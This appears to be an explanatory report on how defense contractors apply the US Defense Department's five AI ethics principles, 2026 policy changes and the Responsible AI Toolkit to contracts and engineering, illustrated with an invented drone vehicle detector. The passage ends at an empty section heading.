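# How Defense Contractors Put Government AI Ethics Principles into Engineering Practice

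## The five principles and how they reach a contractor

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI): its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to all of the Department's AI, in office work as well as in combat. Responsible AI is the Department's name for its programme of applying them from a system's first design to its retirement.

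Companies build most of these systems. Their engineers cannot design or test a product to be "equitable" or "responsible" until someone defines what those words mean for that product. Companies also have no duty to apply the principles until a law or contract requires it.

### The wording of 2020

The official text takes up less than a page, and a memorandum from the Department of Defense (2021) repeats it in full. The principles are easier to understand when applied to a product, so this section uses an invented one called the vehicle detector. It is software on a surveillance drone, and it marks possible military vehicles in the video for a human operator to confirm or reject.

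Under the "responsible" principle, the Department's personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. If the vehicle detector marks something wrongly and an officer acts on it, the officer is still responsible for that action.

Under "equitable", the Department promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Bias in software that screens job applicants would mean treating people unfairly, but in the vehicle detector it means making more errors in some settings than in others. If most of the training images came from deserts, the detector may mistake farm trucks for army trucks much more often in green landscapes. The text does not define bias or set a level at which it becomes unacceptable.

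Under the "traceable" principle, the relevant personnel should understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how to operate it, and an auditor should be able to examine the methods, data sources and design documents. For the vehicle detector, this means the government can find out which images were used to develop the version now flying, and the operator knows what a mark on the screen does and does not mean.

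"Reliable" is the closest of the five principles to ordinary engineering. It calls for each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. If the vehicle detector's stated use is daylight video from a certain height, good test results in daylight are not evidence that it works at night.

Finally, a "governable" system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. The operator of the vehicle detector needs a way to notice when the marks are wrong, and a way to turn them off while keeping the plain video.

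The five principles are written as commitments by the Department of Defense, and contractors are not party to them. The subjects of the five sentences are "DoD personnel", "the Department" and "the Department's AI capabilities"; companies do not appear. The 2021 memorandum went to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of defense agencies, not to suppliers. A company that ignores "equitable" is therefore not breaking a promise it made.

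The company must follow the law that already applies to it and the contract it signs, and in practice its product must also pass the tests the Department requires before fielding it. If the government's buyers write into the contract that the vehicle detector must find a stated share of vehicles under stated conditions, the company has a specific obligation that a tester can check. If they write only that the contractor shall follow the Department's AI principles, the company has an obligation, but nobody can say exactly what it is, and no test can show whether the company has met it. If they write nothing, responsibility for the principle stays with Department personnel, as in the 2020 text, and they must answer for a system they may know little about.

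### From a proposal to 64 lines of effort

The wording of the five principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. Its *AI Principles* (October 2019) came out of a year of consultation: two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises with Department leaders and staff, dozens of interviews, and 13 meetings of an informal working group that included representatives of partner countries.

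The Department adopted the principles on 21 February 2020, after changing the Board's wording in ways that matter to anyone who has to build systems that meet them. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the adopted list as "just about identical" to the Board's, but that is true only of the five labels.

"Equitable" changed most. The Board wanted the Department to avoid unintended bias that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons". The adopted version omits harm and replaces "avoid" with "minimize". This made the principle broader, since any unintended bias now counts, but softer, since a reduction may be enough. If a vehicle detector keeps confusing two models of tank, that is a fault to work on under the adopted text, though it would hardly have counted under the Board's version unless somebody got hurt.

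The Department also made smaller edits. It cut the word "outcomes" from the Board's draft, which had held people responsible for the outcomes of AI as well as its development and use. Under "governable", the Board had provided for "human or automated disengagement" and singled out escalatory behaviour, while the adopted text doesn't specify whether a person or a mechanism switches the system off. Under "reliable", the Department replaced tests of robustness with tests of effectiveness. The Board also warned that one principle may override another in some contexts. The adopted text has no rule for such conflicts, so a project team facing one has to justify its own choice.

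In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles and set out six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work for the Department:

1. governance, meaning oversight and accountability in each part of the Department;
2. warfighter trust, through training and through testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users;
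3. the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, which the Department would manage through systems engineering and risk management;
4. requirements validation, meaning that Responsible AI goes into all applicable AI requirements;
5. a Responsible AI "ecosystem" of allies, universities and industry;
6. the workforce.

The tenets on acquisition and requirements affect contractors most directly, because they cover what the Department buys as well as how its own people behave. Hicks gave a working council 120 days to recommend how to build Responsible AI into acquisition requirements.

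The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, all assigned to organisations inside the Department. Many were to develop tools and processes for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Pathway split the work. The Department's central AI office supplies guidance and policy. The components, meaning the military services, defense agencies and similar bodies, carry out the lines of effort assigned to them and find the staff and resources. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was for components to name or hire Responsible AI leads. A company that sells to both the Army and the Navy may therefore meet two rather different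 versions of Responsible AI.

### Who does what

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Department's work on Responsible AI. It took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had coordinated the principles from their adoption until the Department closed it in 2022. CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Department moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO now describes its job as putting AI tools in the hands of warfighters "at speed and scale", so the office that leads on Responsible AI must also spread AI quickly. These goals need not conflict, since the Department has from the start justified Responsible AI partly on the grounds that people adopt AI faster when they trust it.

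The customer for a system like the vehicle detector is usually a program office, the team inside a service or agency that runs a purchase, rather than CDAO. Officials told GAO that the Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Program offices make most of the day-to-day decisions about such systems. Their staff turn a military need into requirements, manage the contract and judge what the company delivers, so they can make the five principles specific for a contractor or leave them vague.

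The prime contractor holds the contract with the government. Subcontractors have no contract with the Department, so a government requirement reaches them only if the prime contractor writes it into the subcontract. For example, the prime contractor might train the vehicle detector itself but buy the labelled images from a smaller firm. A program office that wants to know who labelled the images, and under what instructions, needs a clause in its own contract and a matching clause in the subcontract. If either clause is missing, the system can easily fail to be "traceable" even when everyone has acted in good faith.

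Test organisations come last in the sequence, though a sensible program office brings them in early. Developmental testers, from the contractor and the government, look for faults and check requirements while the design can still change. Operational testers have typical military users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for the mission. These testers are independent of the program office, so the people who bought the system do not evaluate their own work.

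### Where the principles stand in late 2026

Two documents from 2026 have changed the policy context. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). The strategy prioritizes speed, and Hegseth accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. A section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. A standard "any lawful use" contract clause is to enforce the second rule. He also directs CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

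Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use of AI, and called the ethics principles "conspicuously absent". That is correct, but the published strategy does not order the five principles withdrawn. It does put different content under the name of the programme that exists to apply them. Hegseth also created a monthly board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. This weakens the principles, since the Department adopted them by memorandum and the board can waive any requirement that rests on the memorandum alone.

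The other document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and directs agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", partly through contract terms. Unlike the 2020 principles, these words come with definitions. The table lists them beside the five principles.

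| Principle of 2020 | Nearest word in NSPM-11 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability: performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Close |
| Governable | Controllability: monitoring a system and its outcomes, and correcting it as needed | Close, though only the 2020 text names deactivation |
| Responsible | None of the four | Partial: a separate passage keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties and related duties |
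| Traceable | None of the four | Slight: monitoring a running system produces some records |
| Equitable | None of the four | None |
| None | Robustness: keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | "Reliable" stops at the defined uses |
| None | Steerability: shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives | "Governable" includes intended functions, but not the means of adjusting them |

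Robustness is a broader requirement for a contractor than "reliable" was. If the program office specified the vehicle detector for dry, open country, the 2020 text calls for evidence only about those conditions. Robustness also covers what happens when the drone flies over snow. The company need not promise the same accuracy there, but it is now responsible for addressing how the detector performs.

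Steerability applies better to general-purpose models, which a customer can adjust by instruction or further training, than to a detector with one fixed task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as being steerable "to the commander's intent". That is a natural reading, but the definition mentions only a "given set of objectives", so a contract would have to specify who sets them.

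More of the "Traceable" principle is lost than the table shows, because none of the four definitions covers where the training data came from or how the designers made their choices. A vehicle detector could meet all four in a test even if the government knew almost nothing about how the company made it.

"Equitable" has no counterpart in the newer list. The White House prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", but that means a slant in a model's answers. The unintended bias covered by the 2020 principle includes non-political errors, such as the vehicle detector's trouble with farm trucks. A program office can still demand separate error rates for farm trucks and army trucks as a matter of reliability, provided it names both in the conditions, but the newer list doesn't prompt it to.

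As of early December 2026, the Department appears not to have withdrawn or reworded the five principles. Its announcement of their adoption, Lopez's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), remains on its Chief Information Officer's website, but this is weak evidence because an old news item may simply have been left up. Better evidence is that GAO still defined Responsible AI in October 2026 as the approach that implements the five principles. Officials concede that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

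Further changes are likely. CDAO's policy branch told GAO that it plans to write new AI policy or revise existing policy, in line with executive branch guidance. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and requires a yearly review of the directive. A contractor working on a weapon should confirm with the program office which version applies.

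## Finding out what the contract requires

A company that wants to supply the vehicle detector starts with the solicitation, the documents that describe what the government wants to buy and invite offers. It can run to hundreds of pages, and the duties that concern AI may be anywhere in it, often in passages that don't mention AI. The company needs to find these duties before it sets a price, because under a fixed-price contract it will have to pay for meeting any it missed.

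### Where a duty can sit

The obvious place to look is the statement of work, which describes what the company must do. A variant, the performance work statement, describes the required results instead. A requirement might read, "The software shall mark at least 90 percent of the listed vehicle types in daylight video." The word "shall" makes the requirement binding, and testers can check the software against the 90 percent figure.

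Data deliverables usually have their own list, which gives the format and due date of each document or file the company must hand over. For the vehicle detector, the list could include a test report with every release and a description of the training images. Much of the "traceable" principle depends on this list.

Clauses are standard legal terms. A contract often includes them by number and title alone, so the company has to look up the text elsewhere.

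The solicitation also contains instructions for preparing proposals and the criteria the government will use to score them. Both normally stop applying once the parties sign the contract. A bidder may win the contract by promising separate error rates for farm trucks and army trucks, but the program office will struggle to enforce that promise unless the contract incorporates the proposal or the statement of work repeats the promise.

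Few military AI contracts become public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages about four of them, released through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The companies had to provide risk forecasts and take part in tabletop exercises, and Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Prototype deals are often "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most standard acquisition rules, so a company can't assume that they contain the usual clauses.

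A contractor required to deliver a risk forecast can easily satisfy the requirement with a poor one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had contained little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. A program office can partly address these problems by specifying what a forecast must contain and having someone independent review it.

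### What makes a duty enforceable

The duty has to be in the version both sides signed, which can be surprisingly hard to identify. The released papers included a list of deliverables, one of which was OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. The Department says the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company. An engineer working from a copy on a shared drive could just as easily mistake one version for another.

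Someone must also be able to check whether the company has done what it promised. If it has not, the government can reject a delivery, withhold payment or end the contract for default.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a failure to meet the contract's terms can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The failure must be material, which roughly means that it would have affected the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the government's label on a requirement is relevant to materiality but does not settle it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns of this liability and treats AI contracting as the application of existing rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls, supply chains and ethics to a new technology. Many of a contractor's AI duties will therefore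 come from clauses that were not written for AI.

### The attempt of 2020

Officials knew from the start that the five principles were broad and somewhat vague. They said so to Inside Defense in February 2020 and promised new contracting language and tests.

On 27 May that year, Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at an online event that the center had begun "embedding some of those AI policies, those ethics policies" into its requests for proposals, the most common kind of solicitation. He said this was one of the first times the Department had tried this, and described a "huge internal debate" about how to put the principles into practice in code. MeriTalk linked the remark about requests for proposals to a five-year, $800 million task order for AI to support warfighting operations. The center and the General Services Administration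 (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, had awarded the order to Booz Allen Hamilton on 18 May.

MeriTalk's account doesn't quote the language, which could have been a scored question for bidders, a duty in the statement of work or a passing mention of the five words. Each would have affected Booz Allen's engineers very differently. The account also doesn't cover what happened once work began, so the episode is evidence of little more than intent. Hicks's request a year later for advice on acquisition requirements suggests that the 2020 wording had not become a model for other contracts.

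### Subcontractors and data rights

A flow-down is a duty that a prime contractor copies from its own contract into a subcontract. Some clauses require the prime contractor to do this and specify which subcontractors must receive them. When a clause doesn't require it, the prime contractor has to work out which duties it cannot meet without a supplier's help.

GSA's clause on large language models, in force since 19 October 2026, is a useful pattern, though it is not a Department clause. The law firm Wiley summarizes it in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the purchase. The prime contractor must also notify the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change the contract, within 72 hours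 of a material violation. To demonstrate compliance, it needs the clauses it passed to subcontractors, their attestations and records of its own checks on them. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. Since the Department sometimes buys through GSA, as it did in 2020, a defense supplier may encounter this clause.

The vehicle detector contains no language model, so GSA's clause would not apply to it, but a program office could use the same structure. A prime contractor with 72 hours to report a problem should give its labelling firm less time, perhaps 24 hours. It should also reword the terms it copies into the subcontract so that they specify which company is responsible. If the subcontract says only that "the contractor" shall keep training records, each company may think the other is keeping them.

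A small prime contractor may have little power over a large supplier. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), acknowledges that when an agency buys a model through a reseller, what it can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* points out that an early 2026 draft of the GSA clause made the contractor responsible for its AI supplier. The contractor would then bear a risk it may be unable to control.

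Data rights determine what the government may do with technical information and software, such as copying them or showing them to another company. Under the Department's long-standing scheme, the licence depends largely on who paid for development. The government gets the broadest rights in what it funded alone, and much narrower rights in what a company developed at its own expense. Commercial software generally comes with the seller's usual licence, to the extent federal law allows. These categories predate machine learning, and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its labelled images may not fit neatly into any of them. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators as scrambling to adapt to changing demands over data ownership. The Department of Defense's current rules are in its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*.

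A licence gives the government rights in data but doesn't require anyone to deliver it. Say the prime contractor bought 60,000 labelled images for the vehicle detector, and two years after delivery the program office suspects that the labellers confused two kinds of truck. The government may have broad rights in the images and still be unable to inspect them, because the contract didn't require anyone to deliver or keep them. Or the prime contractor may have kept them under a licence that allows training but forbids sharing. To avoid both problems, the contract has to name the images, set how long the company must keep them and give the government a right to inspect them, and the prime contractor has to buy them on terms that allow this.

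Companies have good reason to resist handing everything over, because a competitor could use the data to copy the product. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights and similarly sensitive technical data where practicable. One compromise is to let government auditors examine the images at the company's premises without taking copies. That works for an inspection, but not if the government later wants another company to retrain the detector. Hegseth's January strategy leans towards making replacement possible, requiring Department of War program managers to get interfaces and documentation good enough for other companies to connect their products without the prime contractor's help.

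### "Any lawful use"

The January strategy gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. As of early December, no standard clause has become public. The Department may have circulated one internally or negotiated the wording contract by contract, so a bidder should ask the contracting officer for the exact text. The strategy also doesn't define "AI services", a term that clearly covers a chatbot subscription but may not cover software installed on a drone.

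The nearest public wording comes from GSA. Its early 2026 draft gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", a term it left undefined. The first draft also required systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", a provision GSA later removed, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026). The licence would prevent the company from forbidding a use, such as the Department's use of the vehicle detector for border surveillance. The output requirement could also require the detector to work for that use.

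The Department's argument, made by its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is that military rules and policies can't be in the hands of one company (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the military may do, and a supplier's usage policy adds a limit that no voter chose. Even Khlaaf, who is critical of these contracts, told The Intercept that it is worrying when private corporations make decisions in warfare that are really the state's obligations.

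Critics reply that "lawful" is a low standard when the customer interprets the law and much of the use is secret. OpenAI, for example, says its signed agreement bars use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, but The Intercept reads the wording as allowing any use the government considers legal. The amendment of February 2026 has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. Anthropic's dispute with the Department was over similar limits.

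Toh and Mullins see a larger problem in the military's decades-long dependence on private technology, which gives companies influence over war whatever the contracts allow. That's plausible, and it is an argument for the government to build more of its own capability, but it doesn't help a contracting officer decide what to put in a contract.

### Control of a fielded system

NSPM-11 addresses a different concern, that a supplier could switch off or alter a system during a war. The White House directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations summarizes this demand as "no kill switches". The stated aim is for the tools to be available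 "when they matter most".

The memorandum bans a capability, which is stricter than banning its use. Suppose the vehicle detector checks in with the company's licence server once a month and stops working if it gets no answer. A promise never to cut off the Department would leave the capability in place, so the company would have to remove the check. The problem is harder to fix when a model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can turn them off. The agency may then have to host the model itself or rely on a promise in the contract.

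Under a separate section, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days.

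The government can terminate a contract for default, which can leave the company paying the extra cost of a replacement, or for convenience, which requires no fault and generally means the government pays for work already done. A company could therefore lose its contract without breaking any clause. The memorandum doesn't define a pattern, and the policies concerned include both the rule on control and a ban on embedding ideological bias. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes a different objection, that the text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

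### The Unbiased AI Principles

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the Department's contracting policy office, sent buyers guidance on two further principles. They come from a 2025 executive order by President Trump and apply to large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to slant answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

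*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three attachments to Tenaglia's memo: a form on which the office that needs the system selects what vendors must disclose, wording for the solicitation, and wording for the contract. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but the Department's components may adapt the templates, so two compliant contracts can differ.

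Vought's guidance, on which the templates are based, requires agencies to request, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card that summarizes training, risks and test scores; materials for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, agencies can ask for more, such as the model's built-in instructions, bias test results and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Agencies should label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

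Vought exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. For those systems, he refers agencies to existing guidelines, including the Department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The White House therefore still treated the Pathway as current in December 2025.

The administration's reason is that agencies need reliable answers free of political slant. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it requires disclosure and doesn't ban any particular model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about GSA's draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). EPIC and three other groups objected to the principles themselves, calling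 them ill-defined in comments on the same draft. The groups have a point, because truthfulness can be tested on questions with known answers, but testing for neutrality requires someone to decide what a neutral answer is.

### How the terms fit the five principles

| Principle | "Any lawful use" | NSPM-11's rule on control | Unbiased AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Supports in part: officers decide, and answer for it | Supports | Untouched |
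| Equitable | Untouched | Untouched | Slight support: covers political slant in answers |
| Traceable | Untouched | Supports: the government must know of material changes | Supports: model cards and training summaries |
| Reliable | Strains: allows uses that nobody has tested | Supports, but can delay repairs | Supports in part: truthfulness and stated uncertainty |
| Governable | Strains if the company must remove safeguards | Supports government control, but limits the company's | Slight support: users can report bad outputs |

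"Any lawful use" conflicts with the "reliable" principle, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses. The company can reduce the conflict by specifying permitted uses separately from performance. For example, its contract for the vehicle detector could let the Department use the software anywhere but state that the 90 percent figure applies only to daylight video. A unit could then use the detector at night, but it would have no evidence that the marks are accurate. The company should also put this warning in the operator's manual, because few operators will ever see the contract.

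NSPM-11 mostly strengthens the "governable" principle, since it leaves the government in control of turning the system off. But if the company is the first to notice a fault, such as a new camera making the vehicle detector mark shadows as trucks, it can't disable the feature or send a correction without approval. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve an urgent fix, and set a time limit for the answer.

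The January strategy adds to the pressure by calling for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and making this a primary criterion for buying them. Each new model is a material change, so within those 30 days the government would have to approve it and, under "reliable", somebody would have to test it. This is feasible if the tests are ready before the model arrives. Otherwise, judging by the strategy, testing would probably be cut back to meet the deadline.

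### Listing the duties in a solicitation

The person who does this should be able to read both a contract and a test plan, or should work with someone who can.

1. Collect the solicitation, its attachments and amendments, and the full text of every clause it cites by number. Check for deviations, which are memos that temporarily replace parts of the regulations. The Department issued them for more than half of its acquisition supplement in December 2025, and MSLaw notes that contractors find them hard to follow because they are not yet in the regulation's own text.
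2. Read for substance. Duties that concern AI may appear under software, data, testing, cybersecurity, updates or training.
3. Copy each duty word for word, with its location, who must act, by when, how anyone will check it and what follows from failure.
4. Mark each one as binding, scored or guidance.
5. Mark the duties that depend on a supplier, and the data rights each one needs.
6. Send written questions about anything vague before bids are due. An answer is safe to rely on only once the government has put it into an amendment.
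7. Repeat the comparison with the signed contract, and again after every modification.

For the vehicle detector, part of the list might look like this:

| Text | Location | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The software shall mark at least 90 percent of the listed vehicle types in daylight video" | Statement of work | Binding and checkable | Ask which vehicles are on the list |
| "Deliver labelling instructions and label error rates with each release" | Data deliverables | Binding and checkable | Flow down to the labelling firm |
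| "The contractor shall follow the Department's AI principles" | Statement of work | Binding, but nobody can check it | Ask for a definition or propose one |
| "Explain how you would apply the AI principles" | Proposal instructions | Scored | Promise only what the price covers |
| "Program staff should consult the Pathway" | Background | Guidance for the government | None, but expect questions about it |

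The most common mistake is to get the fourth step wrong, by assuming either too many duties or too few. A company may mistake the Pathway's 64 lines of effort for its own duties and price its bid to include work that the Department assigned to itself. Or it may ignore the Unbiased AI wording in its statement of work because Vought exempted national security systems and the templates are adaptable. The exemption only means that the contracting officer didn't have to include the wording, and the company has to comply with it once it is in the signed contract.

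## Assessing the risks with the Toolkit and its alternatives

A company can meet every term of its contract and still deliver a detector whose false alarm sends a patrol after a farmer's truck. CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, offers a way to look for such problems early. It is a public web application with assessment questions, worksheets and links to software tools, and it doesn't require an account.

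The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own, according to CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, so a contractor does not have to use it unless the contract requires it. It is still worth using because lawyers and security officials will later ask for much of the same evidence. Directive 3000.09 also requires weapon projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the five principles, which a completed assessment can help them do.

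### The vehicle detector in numbers

This assessment uses the vehicle detector as its example, with invented figures. An Army program office wants the detector to recognise 12 types of vehicle from a height of 500 to 1,500 metres, over open country, farmland and forest. The software marks each vehicle it detects with a box on the screen, and the marks the operator confirms go to an intelligence officer. The officer may use them to plan a patrol or a strike, but the software does not control any weapons.

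Of the 60,000 training images, 45,000 show open country, 12,000 show farmland and only 3,000 show forest. In an early test with 1,000 vehicles, the detector found 799 of the 850 in open country and farmland (94 percent) and 105 of the 150 in forest (70 percent). With 904 found in all, the detector already meets the contract's 90 percent figure, even though it misses 30 percent of the vehicles in forest.

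On 20 trial flights, the detector made 400 marks, 60 of them on civilian trucks. The company also added 50 marks it knew to be wrong to recorded video and replayed the video to a group of operators. The operators confirmed 18 of the wrong marks.

### The six steps of SHIELD

The Toolkit centres on an assessment called SHIELD, named after the initials of its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect by continuous monitoring. The activities roughly follow the life of a product, though some come up at more than one stage.

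No single person can answer all the questions, so each item has a table of roles, which Johnson and Hanna (2024) explain in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*. The "responsible" person does the work, the "accountable" person gives final approval, and others support the work, give advice or receive the result. The roles range from mission commanders and program managers to data stewards and test specialists. According to CDAO's instructions, a user can filter the questions by role, principle or discipline, so a tester does not have to read the questions for lawyers.

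The government does most of the work in *Set foundations*, through the users who have the need, the official who owns the requirements, and legal and policy experts. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists questions for this step about lessons from similar projects, the laws and policies that apply, the people the system affects, its intended uses and the degree of human control. The team must also identify a senior owner for the legal, ethical and safety risks, and check whether suitable data exist. The step produces a reasoned list of applicable rules, a map of stakeholders and a description of the use. Checking the vehicle detector's data at this point would have shown that forest makes up 5 percent of the images.

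In *hone operationalizations*, the requirements owner and the engineers translate the military need into functions and then into technical specifications. Risk specialists help the team examine what could go wrong, including unintended uses. The team then writes statements of concern, short factual sentences that each name a risk to deal with. CDAO wants each statement to have an estimated impact and likelihood, a way to track its priority, and options for reducing the risk. Each also needs a method of assessment and benchmarks of success and failure.

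Data scientists check how people collected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will be used, and whether they are out of date. They record the answers in a data card, a short description of a dataset. The team should also ask whether AI suits the task or a simpler tool would do. The main documents from this step are the worksheet of concerns and the data card.

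The supplier has the most to do in the *Improve and innovate* step. Developers reduce the risks on the worksheet, while the acquisition staff settle usage rights, access for auditors and who is responsible if a purchased component fails. CDAO asks whether both the customer and the vendor have budgeted for 11 kinds of work, including monitoring, retraining, user training, audits and retiring the system. A bidder should read this list before setting a price, even though it appears in the third step. The documents for this step are updated cards for the data, model and system, and a traceability matrix that connects each version of the model to its test results.

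Test specialists lead the *evaluate status* step. They test components separately and together, and they check how the system copes with disturbed inputs, deliberate attacks, changing data and human error. Operational testing follows on the hardware troops will use, along with a check that users' training worked. The results go back into the worksheet and the risk assessment. If performance in forests has risen from 70 to 88 percent, for example, the concern stays on the list with a lower likelihood.

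*Log for traceability* needs the program manager, the contractor's support staff and the senior leaders who oversee them. They set up a way to report concerns, decide how to protect whistleblowers, and agree on how to find the root cause of a failure and who will audit what. They produce an incident procedure and an audit procedure. CDAO also suggests dashboards for senior leaders, and sensibly asks what the team has done to make sure the leaders understand them.

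The operators and whoever maintains the software carry out the last activity, *detect by continuous monitoring*. They watch for falling performance, new uses and loss of skill among the users, and they need a procedure for switching the system off or returning to an earlier version. They also write a retirement plan that sets the conditions for taking the system out of service.

The team should address questions labeled "gate" before moving to the next stage, but in many cases it has to set the passing threshold itself. For the vehicle detector, a gate might require detecting at least 85 percent of vehicles in forest before any operational test. Because the process is voluntary, a gate is effective only if the program office is willing to delay the project over it.

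### Three statements of concern

CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* pair each risk with possible mitigations. One concern is that system failures will cause risky downtime, and the suggested mitigations are studying past incidents and having a process for returning to an earlier version. The examples are general enough to fit almost any project, so they are useful as prompts. They are poor text to copy because a statement for a real product should include something specific to that product.

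| Statement of concern | How to measure it | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| The detector may miss military vehicles in forest, because only 3,000 of its 60,000 training images show forest. | Share of vehicles found in forest, reported separately (now 70 percent) | Collect and label more forest images; warn the operator when the drone is over forest |
| The detector may mark civilian trucks as military, which could put the people in them in danger. | Civilian trucks as a share of all marks (now 60 of 400) | Add images of farm and delivery trucks, with labels that tell them apart from army trucks |
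| Operators may confirm marks without looking at the video, so that the human check protects nobody. | Share of deliberately wrong marks that operators confirm (now 18 of 50) | Show fewer marks; require a close-up view before the operator can confirm |

The middle column gives the baselines. Without them, the team could report next year that it had "addressed" forest performance, and nobody could tell how much it had improved.

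Addressing one concern can also worsen another. The company could find more vehicles in forest by lowering the confidence the software needs to mark an object, but the software would then mark more civilian trucks. The operators would have more boxes to check and would probably check each one less carefully. CDAO asks teams to decide which type of error matters more. Here the program office should decide, because it knows what happens after a vehicle is marked. The company should show the office how many more civilian trucks the software would mark for each improvement in forest detection.

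The assessment links to software that can help with mitigation. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 tools, most of them open-source, and CDAO warns that a listing is not an endorsement. Department staff still need the normal approvals before they install one. In its example of an object-detection project, CDAO points to tools for "competence estimation", which estimate whether a system can handle a given case. Some measure how uncertain the model is, and others detect images unlike those it was trained on. Either kind could alert the operator that the detector may be unreliable over snow. Forest is a harder case, because the training images included some forest and the model may give wrong answers there with high confidence.

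### Scoring the risks

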